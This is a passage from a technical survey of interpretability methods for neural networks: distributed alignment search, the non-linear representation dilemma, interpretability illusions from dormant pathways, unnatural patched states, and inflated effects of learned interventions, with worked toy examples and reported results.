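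The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of its training. How well the algorithm matched it before then depended on the map:

| Alignment map | When IIA was near-perfect |
|---|---|
| RevNet, 8 layers | Throughout training, including before the first step |
| RevNet, 4 layers | Throughout, except for a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | Only later in training |
| Rotation | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

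The rotation's IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy, as we would expect from a method that detects a learned mechanism. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to believe that the model encodes the variable linearly, but they can't justify the intuition formally. But the rotation's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task.

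A failure to find an alignment was not reliable either. In one of five training runs of the largest model, the model learned the task but even a complex map failed to align with it. Sutter and colleagues suspect they hadn't trained the map well enough. The loss for one map on the smallest model stayed flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then suddenly dropped, so a researcher who stopped at step 5,000 would have reported no alignment.

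### Networks with a known algorithm

In both experiments, nobody knew which algorithm the trained network really used. Sutter and colleagues therefore also built networks for which they did know. The task has six objects in three pairs. If L, M and R say whether the left, middle and right pairs match, the answer is

(L and M) or (M and R) = M and (L or R)

The two sides of this equation are different algorithms. The first, And-Or-And, stores "L and M" and "M and R". The second, And-Or, stores M and "L or R". If the middle pair doesn't match, And-Or-And stores only two "false" values, while And-Or still stores whether either of the other pairs matches.

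Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the And-Or-And variables in its second layer and another to hold the And-Or variables there. They then froze each network and tested it for both algorithms:

| Algorithm the network learned | Rotation, same algorithm | Rotation, other algorithm | RevNet, either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | About 100% | About 75% | Nearly 100% |
| And-Or | About 100% | About 65% | About 100% |

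Rotations identified the right algorithm both times, while RevNets could barely distinguish the two. This is the clearest evidence that a high IIA with a flexible map does little to identify which algorithm a network uses. The result is weaker evidence for rotations, because training had forced each network to store its variables in fixed groups of neurons, where a rotation is certain to find them. A network that stored the same variables non-linearly might have failed the test with a rotation.

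### The dilemma and some replies

Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly, but if they allow any map, they can match the network to almost any algorithm that solves the task. This revives the earlier debate about how complex a probe should be, which supporters of interventions had hoped to avoid.

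One reply is to allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues report that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly. But they note that most studies assume linear encodings, and a study that searches only for linear encodings can't find any others. Some smaller recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols do use a non-linear encoding, in which a vector's direction represents the symbol and its length represents the position. The symbols at two positions can then lie along the same line, so no subspace holds one without the other.

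Restricting the map also doesn't guarantee a single answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) requires the maps from the state to the simplified description and back to be linear and never lengthen a vector. This prevents a map from magnifying tiny differences between states, like those that still distinguished the objects in the hierarchical equality network. But the paper notes that several alignment maps can still exist between the same network and algorithm. DAS can also overstate an effect even with a linear map, because it trains the map to produce that effect.

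Another reply is to test the map on inputs unlike its training data. The main experiment with Pythia used new test sentences but reused the names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even a RevNet failed on the random model. It still aligned perfectly on the trained model, where a rotation also did reasonably well. The map for the random model had apparently learned to handle particular names, much as a probe can memorise a label for each word. The trained model seems to represent the order of the names independently of which names they are.

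This is strong evidence that the choice of test set matters, although it comes from one model size and one algorithm. The theorem still holds, because the map in its proof works on every possible input and so would pass any test of this kind. But that map follows no pattern that training could learn from a sample. Testing on new inputs is therefore mainly a check on what training found, and a stricter one the more those inputs differ from the training inputs.

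Comparing the trained network with random ones would also have exposed the problem. With an eight-layer RevNet, the random and trained versions of the largest Pythia model both had an IIA close to 100%, so the score isn't evidence of anything the model learned. With a rotation, their IIAs clearly differed. But this comparison can't help us choose between two algorithms if both match the trained network better than they match a random one.

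### Does a perfect match explain anything?

Philosophers raised a similar problem long before DAS. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that, on a naive view of what it takes to run a program, physical systems run far too many programs. Others replied that a system must also respond correctly to interventions. Geiger and colleagues point out that, by the theorem, this stricter requirement doesn't solve the problem either if the map can be any reversible function.

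They accept the result. In their view, a network that matches an algorithm under some reversible map implements it in a minimal sense, because a researcher can use the map to work out how to change the network to get any output the algorithm predicts. But they argue that not every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. In the example with ℓ and a, they agree that we might not want to explain the network's success by saying it compares two relations.

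Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation should also predict what a system will do in new situations. For example, we might explain a child's success on the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces by saying that the child compares two relations. If that is right, the child should also succeed with arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, the explanation was too general. Geiger and colleagues cite work on language models in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would get unfamiliar versions of a task right.

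This standard is reasonable, but it gives up researchers' original hope that a high IIA would by itself show how a network computes. Under this standard, a high IIA shows only that someone with the right map can control the network, and the map may be doing most of the computation. Geiger and colleagues also write that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding such maps, and that even RevNets with several layers couldn't learn them. That is true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but RevNets learned near-perfect maps for most of the other algorithms.

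A perfect match may also leave it unclear where the network holds each of the algorithm's variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes this point about exact transformations, in which the network and the algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions. To locate a variable, a researcher must also assign it its own block of the network's variables. The map in Sutter and colleagues' proof assigns each variable its own coordinate, but every coordinate identifies the whole input. Swapping the coordinates of two variables in the same layer would work just as well, so a variable's coordinate doesn't show where the network holds it.

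### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Many explanations can fit the same network even without a flexible map. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They searched for explanations in two ways. First, they listed every part of the network that computes XOR perfectly on its own, and every consistent way to label the neurons in each part as logic gates such as AND and OR. Second, they started from two formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched each formula's variables with an IIA of 100%.

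| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Ways to label each circuit's neurons, on average | 535.8 |
| Labelled circuits in total | 45,543 |
| Perfect alignments with the two formulas | 159 |

Both formulas had perfect alignments, although they describe different steps. The alignments used groups of neurons, without a rotation or RevNet, so even the strictest of Sutter and colleagues' three kinds of map wouldn't have ensured a unique answer.

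Another of their XOR networks shows how one circuit can have so many labellings. A neuron in its first hidden layer is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are 1. To label the neuron as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose a cut-off and count any activation above it as 1. The neuron is a NAND gate (0 only if both inputs are 1) with a cut-off of −0.003, and a NOR gate (1 only if both inputs are 0) with a cut-off of 0.321. One circuit in this network had 24 possible labellings, half with NAND for this neuron and half with NOR.

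The totals exaggerate how much the explanations differ. The NAND and NOR labels are both crude descriptions of a neuron that roughly counts its inputs. Also, if a circuit is perfect, adding a connection that makes no difference creates another perfect circuit. However, the search left out labels for groups of neurons, and including them would have raised the number of labellings.

The number of valid explanations grew with the size of the network. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which they found no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

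By contrast, training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations. The number fell as the gates increased from one to four, then stopped changing significantly. This gives some reason to hope that large models, which have to use the same neurons for many tasks, are less ambiguous than an XOR network with spare capacity.

Méloux and colleagues found no sign of this in a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. But they had made those layers only three neurons wide to make the search feasible, so the result is weak evidence about how ambiguous a large language model is.

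### A fault in the method or a fact about the network?

Méloux and colleagues don't insist that an explanation must be unique. Several explanations may work equally well if they only have to predict or control a network. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Simplicity wouldn't always be a good way to choose between explanations, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different one.

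Some of the ambiguity comes from the network itself. If two parts of a network can each compute XOR alone, both circuits exist, just as language models have backup heads that take over when others fail. Reporting one of them as "the" circuit would be a mistake. The ambiguity between NAND and NOR comes from how the researcher describes the neuron, and it disappears if the neuron is described as having three levels.

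But the result for And-Or and And-Or-And shows a fault in the method. The two algorithms always give the same answer but store different intermediate variables, and Sutter and colleagues had trained each network to store one set and not the other. A test of how the network computes should have distinguished the two algorithms, but with a RevNet it did not.

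## Can an intervention succeed through a pathway the model does not normally use?

Restricting DAS to rotations stops the alignment map from carrying out an algorithm's last step, but interventions can still give spurious results. Patching along a single direction can put a network into a state that no input produces. The rest of the network may then give the predicted output through connections that are normally inactive.

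### Three hidden numbers

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes a number x, computes the hidden state (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2 × h2 + h3. The output always equals x, and h3 carries the signal. Although h1 also holds x, it is *causally disconnected*, meaning that it has no effect on the output. The value h2 is *dormant* because it could change the output but is zero for every input.

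Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).

| What the patch copies from the source | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Both h1 and h2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between h1 and h2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last row uses the unit vector v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The base's component along v is 1/√2 and the source's is 5/√2. The patch adds the difference, 4/√2, times v, which is (2, 2, 0). Of h1 and h2, only h1 differs between the two inputs, but a patch along v changes both equally, so part of the difference ends up in h2, where it affects the output. For any base x and source x′, the patched state is ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and the output is x′, the same as if the researcher had patched h3.

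Patching along a direction v can change the output as intended only if the activations for the two inputs differ along v and v influences the output. Here the disconnected direction supplies the difference and the dormant direction supplies the influence. If v makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, the patch shifts the activation along the dormant direction by cos α × sin α times the difference between the inputs along the disconnected direction. This shift is largest at 45 degrees, so a search for the strongest effect will tend to mix the two directions equally.

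### The same effect in GPT-2

Transformers have many disconnected directions. Each layer of GPT-2 small contains an MLP with 3,072 hidden neurons, whose output weights map their activations to 768 numbers. Changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations therefore have no effect on later computation.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the task with John and Mary. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The layer 8 MLP sits between these two groups of heads, but Kevin Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find a single direction for the signal in that MLP's hidden neurons, and another in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output, just after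 layer 8.

The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average, which is the intended result of the patch here.

| What the patch copies | Reduction in logit difference | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, all hidden neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
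| Residual stream, whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying all of the MLP's activations slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name, but copying only one direction among them removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. The test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates, so the effect was not due to DAS overfitting its training examples.

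The residual-stream direction kept much more of its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the three main name-copying heads don't read. They chose this test because every direction in the residual stream is connected to something later in the model. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Its effect was larger than that of copying the whole state, which may have a geometric explanation.

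A control with random weights casts doubt on the MLP result. Makelov and colleagues gave a copy of the MLP random weights, trained DAS on its hidden neurons, and added the change caused by the patch to the real MLP's output. The resulting direction reduced the logit difference even more than the one found in the trained MLP. The effect therefore depends on the MLP's position between heads that send a signal and heads that receive it, and is not evidence that the MLP learned to carry that signal.

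### Editing a fact without finding it

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. For example, a researcher can patch from a sentence about the Colosseum to try to make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Directions trained with DAS often changed the model's answers in this way. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP had almost no effect.

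This matters for ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues developed for editing facts. ROME changes an MLP's output weights from W to W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. Compare what the edit and a patch along v add to the MLP's output when its hidden activations are u:

edit: (b·u) a

patch: (v·u_source − v·u) Wv

The patch and the ROME edit both add a fixed vector, scaled by a number that depends on u's component along a single direction. Makelov and colleagues proved that every such patch has a matching edit with the same effect on the MLP's output at the patched word. They also closely approximated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 with a similar intervention that did not require v to have length 1. Without the disconnected part, the intervention barely raised the probability of the new fact.

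An edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, one the model doesn't normally use, in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the editing method ROME works even in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored. Using a dormant pathway is acceptable for an edit, since edits are meant to change the model, but a successful edit doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

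### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that such directions are common but deny that they are illusions. A network's states naturally vary both along directions that later weights read and along directions they ignore, and a distributed representation will usually overlap with both. If an intervention loses some of its effect when the part that later weights ignore is removed, that may be an ordinary result of this overlap.

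Wu and colleagues show that the test can reject a sound result by applying it to h3 in the three-number network. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0, and a remainder of (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the full direction moves the output from 1 to 5, but patching with the remainder moves it only to 1.8, so h3 keeps 20% of its effect and looks like an illusion.

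That 20% comes from using a vector shorter than 1. Patching along a subspace requires a vector of length 1, and the output reaches 5 when the remainder is rescaled to that length. Wu and colleagues wrongly claim that rescaling would make the loss larger, but their conclusion about the toy network still holds. With rescaling, the direction halfway between h1 and h2 also keeps its full effect. Without it, that direction keeps 40%, twice as much as h3. Neither version of the test identifies the supposed illusion, because this network's output depends on only one direction, and patching along that direction always gives the source's output. The test is more informative for the MLP in GPT-2, which has a 768-dimensional output.

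The toy network also has no privileged set of coordinates. Define

d1 = (h1 + h2)/√2

d2 = (−h1 + h2 − 2h3)/√6

d3 = (−h1 + h2 + h3)/√3

and the output becomes √2 × d1 + √3 × d3. For every input, d3 is zero. Now d1, the supposed illusion, carries the signal, while d2 is disconnected and d3 is dormant. In these coordinates h3 is a mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions, which is exactly the complaint against d1 in the original ones. Makelov and colleagues give this rotation themselves and concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy. Their defence is that the equivalent rotation in a real model would mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream, and that a model's components do different enough jobs to be worth keeping apart.

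Wu and colleagues also question the experiments, interpreting an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find anything because GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the name sentences right. In their own work on Alpaca, a larger language model, they saw an IIA of around 85%. They add that a large percentage reduction in logit difference can mean very little. For example, a patch that lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 roughly halves the logit difference without changing the model's choice.

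GPT-2 starts with a much stronger preference for the right name than in that example. The average logit difference is about 3.5, or odds of roughly 33 to 1, and a reduction of 46.7% leaves odds of about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues also point out that several heads normally share this signal, so we shouldn't expect any single component to reverse the answer alone. A researcher using IIA would have had reason to reject this direction, but one who followed Zhang and Nanda's advice to measure logit differences could have taken it for a real part of the mechanism.

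The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that works for only one pair supports nothing more interesting than the rule "return the source's answer", and Wu and colleagues say they wouldn't endorse such a design. In the later conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both that version and the reply. The objection matters less for the link to ROME, because ROME also edits one fact at a time.

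The two sides still disagree about what the MLP does when nobody intervenes. In the toy network, let p = (h1 + h2)/√2 and q = (h2 − h1)/√2. The output is √2 × p + √2 × q + h3, whose terms are x, −x and x. One can say that the network ignores h1, or that it uses h1 twice and the two contributions cancel. A patch along p changes one contribution and leaves the other, so it changes the output on either view. Wu and colleagues regard such a result as a genuine discovery about the network's latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of the true explanation, but find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains useful signals that exactly cancel.

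The result with random weights supports Makelov and colleagues if the claim at issue is that training gave the MLP this role, but it is irrelevant if the goal is only to control the model's output.

### States that no input produces

The patched state (3, 2, 1) never occurs naturally, because h2 is zero for every input. Researchers who rejected every intervention that leaves the network's natural range of states would have to reject a great many, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*.

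Suppose the natural states for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. A patch that takes the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) produces (r, r), which is outside the disc, at a distance of √2 × r from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that the same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes, since every combination of values lies inside such a box. They also found that patched states diverged from natural ones in published setups for DAS and for mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two groups' average states. States reconstructed by a sparse autoencoder also diverged.

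A patch can move activations outside their natural range without doing harm. If the next layer has weights W and the patch adds a vector n with Wn = 0, then W(h + n) = Wh and the layer's output is unchanged. Making a value unusually large can also be harmless if later layers use only its sign. Grant and colleagues don't offer a general list of harmless departures from the natural range, because whether a departure does harm depends on the claim being made.

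Even the uncontroversial patch in the three-number network produces a state that never occurs naturally. Copying h3 gives (1, 0, 5), but h1 and h3 are equal in every natural state. This state is 2.83 away from the nearest natural one, while the disputed patch's state, (3, 2, 1), is only 2.45 away. Judging the patches by their distance from natural states would therefore make the uncontroversial one look more suspect.

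Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway or changes behavior in ways that a test may miss. In their example, a layer receives four numbers and has three units:

u1 = max(0, 0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5)

u2 = max(0, h2 − 0.5)

u3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The network chooses class A if the units' sum is positive. There are two natural states for each class, and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the class B states should turn them into class A:

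| State | u1 | u2 | u3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B state after the patch, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B state after the patch, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed. In one case, however, the whole effect comes from u3, which is inactive for every natural state.

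Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched state to the nearest point between natural states of the target class. In this example, that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where u3 is inactive and the sum is 0, and they conclude that the hidden pathway was responsible. But the other patched state, which had worked through a unit that class A normally uses (u1), moves to the same point and also loses its effect. A success that disappears after this correction therefore isn't necessarily spurious.

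In an extended version of the network, a later layer also receives a number from the context and can choose a third class, C. After the patch that activates u3, the network chooses A when this number is below 0.75 and C when it is between 0.75 and 1. Unpatched states never lead to C in that range, but a researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this change.

To keep patched states closer to natural ones, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training:

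penalty = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

Here ĥ is the patched state, and h* is the average of natural states in which the algorithm's variables have the values that the patch should produce. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this penalty a small weight brought patched states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In a simulated task with ten classes, training only on a version of the penalty, instead of on outputs, reduced a measure of the gap between patched and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 99% in both cases. Maps trained this way also transferred better to classes with a different spacing.

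The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful departures. Grant and colleagues say that it isn't guaranteed to remove hidden pathways, and that they have no general method for telling which departures are harmful.

### Planting pathways to find

To test such a method, researchers need interventions they know succeeded for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created them by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They then ran 1,405,500 interventions on two tasks, subject-verb agreement and continuing a sentence like "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

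Each pathway consisted of 24 units in a later MLP layer. A unit's activation is

a = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the layer's input at the final word, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly above the highest value of u·x on any of the benchmark's prompts. The unit therefore stays at zero on all of them and leaves the model's answers unchanged, but an intervention that pushes x far enough along u activates it. Half of the directions were ones along which x normally varies a lot, so that an exaggerated natural change could activate them. The others were directions along which it hardly varies.

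For every intervention, Liu and Chen compared the model's answer with the pathways on and off. If an intervention produced the intended answer but the answer reversed with the pathways off, they labelled it a wrong-mechanism success. They then tested whether various measures could distinguish these cases from other successful interventions.

Distance from natural states failed to identify interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, so these interventions tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push is enough to activate a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one.

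Their alternative looks at what happens after the intervention. It reruns the model while keeping every later MLP neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, a step called clamping. It then measures how much of the decision disappears:

score = max(0, loss of logit difference in favour of the chosen answer) / typical logit difference

The method needs no labels for the pathways. A variant first moves each layer's activations towards similar natural ones, to detect unusual combinations as well as unusual values. The table gives the lowest and highest average AUROC across the four models and two tasks.

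| What each planted unit acts through | Distance (local PCA) | Clamping | Moving, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new unit | 0.21–0.60 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| One existing neuron | 0.26–0.59 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| 128 existing neurons, each kept in its natural range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores in the first three rows are less impressive than they look, because those pathways push neurons out of range and clamping brings them back into range. Clamping a new unit to its natural range sets it to zero, which is almost the same as the operation that defines the labels. Liu and Chen therefore treat these rows as a sanity check.

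The last row matters most, because each neuron's activation looks normal and only the combination is unnatural. Clamping alone scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Moving the activations before clamping raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 for both Pythia models and for Qwen on agreement, but the scores on pronouns were only 0.48 for Qwen and 0.57 for GPT-2. No method in the study reliably detected such pathways in Qwen on pronouns.

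Individual scores are also imprecise. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and the AUROC of clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

### What DAS does when a shortcut exists

Liu and Chen also trained DAS directly on the models with planted pathways. For the three types that push neurons out of range, the table shows the share of DAS's successes in which the planted pathways supplied more than half of the decision.

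| Model | Pronouns | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

On pronouns, the planted shortcut was usually easier for DAS to use than the model's own mechanism. On agreement, GPT-2 has a strong natural signal, and DAS mostly used it. These figures show that DAS can reach a high IIA while almost entirely missing the natural mechanism. They don't measure how often DAS goes wrong in ordinary models, because Liu and Chen deliberately made the shortcuts powerful. A push one standard deviation past the threshold changes the logit difference by about 3.

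To keep DAS from using the natural signal, Liu and Chen excluded the 32 directions along which the states vary most, as well as the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model. On pronouns, the restricted DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, and on average at least 76% of those successes came mostly from the planted pathways.

In a smaller experiment on pronouns with GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of DAS successes that relied mostly on pathways the model does not normally use from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. This penalty applies to the effects of a patch, unlike the penalty from Grant and colleagues, which applies to the patched state itself. It did not fix the restricted version of DAS, where 92% to 100% of the remaining successes still relied mostly on such pathways. When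 no solution through the model's normal pathways is available, the penalty makes solutions through other pathways rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

### Do unmodified models have hidden pathways?

Finally, Liu and Chen applied clamping to the original models, with a third task that involves two names. They counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than a typical natural logit difference. At most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions, including DAS, were suspicious in GPT-2 and Pythia, and none were in Qwen.

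Liu and Chen ran restricted DAS in Pythia 6.9B, excluding only the direction of greatest variation and the one that ordinary DAS had found. It still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes was suspicious. The natural signal probably extends over several directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect of a distributed representation. Success with the main direction excluded therefore does not by itself indicate an illusion.

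With the same restriction in Qwen, 49 of 154 successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on pronouns were suspicious. All of them came from patches at the final word that pushed normally active neurons outside their usual range. These are candidates, not confirmed cases, because nobody knows Qwen's true mechanism. The clamping itself may also affect later layers, which would exaggerate the model's dependence on those neurons.

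The low rates elsewhere are evidence against only one kind of hidden pathway, the kind that pushes neurons out of range. In the models with planted pathways, the same criterion detected 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when neurons went out of range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range. The criterion also covers only MLP neurons at the final word, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention.

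The low rates also don't settle the argument between Makelov and Wu. Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions and therefore recommend using DAS. Makelov and colleagues warned mainly about directions inside MLP layers, which Liu and Chen didn't patch.

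## Does the training objective inflate the effect of a learned intervention?

In Makelov and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2, copying one learned direction of the residual stream had a larger effect than copying the whole state, which contains that direction. Other published results show the same pattern. Tigges and colleagues (2024) used DAS to find a direction for the sentiment of film reviews in Pythia-1.4b, then patched it at every word position of a layer. This moved the output 109.8% as far as replacing the whole review did, whereas copying the entire layer moves it exactly 100%. On the CausalGym benchmark, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) asks whether this excess comes from the network or from how DAS is trained.

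### A benchmark that rewards large effects

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared seven ways of choosing a direction on 29 tasks about English grammar. One task pairs "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", with "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". They patched each direction from the source sentence into the base sentence and measured how far the odds moved:

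score = log [ (p(is) / p(are) before the patch) × (p(are) / p(is) after the patch) ]

A patch with no effect scores 0, and one that turns odds of 4 to 1 for "is" into 4 to 1 for "are" scores log 16, or 2.77. Each method's overall score is the average over layers of its score at the part of the sentence where it did best in that layer.

They also ran a control task whose correct answers were the arbitrary words "dog" and "give", and used it to calculate each method's selectivity.

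| Model | DAS | Probe | Difference of means | DAS selectivity | Probe selectivity | Difference-of-means selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| Pythia 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

(Selectivity can exceed the score because a control score can be negative.)

A score of 10.74 means the odds were multiplied by about 46,000. But DAS could also make the models say "dog" and "give", and in the larger models it was less selective than a linear probe. Arora and colleagues concluded that much of DAS's advantage came from access to the model's outputs during training. They also found that DAS had an effect in a newly initialised model.

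In an appendix, Arora and colleagues give scores for whole-state patching, which they call "a significantly more expressive intervention than any methods we tested". Yet DAS scored much higher. In one task, a sentence that starts with "No consultant" should continue with "ever", and one that starts with "The consultant" with "never". The smallest model, Pythia 14M, gave the right word the higher probability only 38% of the time. Whole-state patching scored 0.10, so the model's states carried almost nothing that would change its answer, yet DAS scored 5.50.

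Even the learning rate affects the size of the measured effect. During tuning on the same model, DAS averaged 1.63 with the learning rate from earlier work and 3.91 with a rate five times higher. By comparison, whole-state patching averages 1.40 on the benchmark. Arora and colleagues chose the higher rate because the lower one "understated performance", but that reasoning holds only if a larger effect is a better result.

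### Why a part can exceed the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz use whole-state patching as their reference because it involves no training, so it transfers exactly what the network computed at a site. They measure the output by z, the log odds of the source's answer over the base's. The *total effect*, T, is the change in z when the source input replaces the base input entirely.

Let Δ be the difference between the source state and the base state, and let w be the gradient of z, which says how strongly z responds to a small change in each coordinate of the state. If the changes are small enough for z to respond linearly, then

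effect of whole-state patching = w·Δ

effect of patching along a direction d of length 1 = (w·d)(d·Δ)

In the second line, d·Δ is how far the patch moves the state along d, and w·d is how strongly the output responds to that movement. The average of their product over many pairs of inputs is dᵀMd, where M is the average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ).

Patching along every direction in a complete perpendicular set moves the state by exactly Δ, so the directions' separate effects add up to w·Δ. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than all of them together only if the effects of the others add up to a negative number, which means that together they move the output back towards the base's answer.

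For example, suppose the state has two coordinates, the source differs from the base by Δ = (1, 0), and the gradient is w = (1, 1).

| What the patch copies | Movement of the state | Effect on z |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The direction perpendicular to that, (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

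The variable lies along the first coordinate, and patching that coordinate gives an effect of exactly 1. The direction in the third row has a larger effect because it also raises the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs but affects the output. The direction in the last row lowers the second coordinate by the same amount, so its effect is negative. That negative effect only undoes the shift that the third row's patch created, and is not a separate mechanism opposing the first.

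The two effects in the last rows, 1.207 and −0.207, are the eigenvalues of M, which are the largest and smallest effects that any single direction can have. Their sum is the effect of copying the whole state. If w were (0, 1), copying the whole state would have no effect, but the direction halfway between Δ and w would still have an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this dormant-pathway construction.

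When every pair of inputs shares the same readout direction w, the largest possible effect depends on a single angle, θ, between w and the average change of the state:

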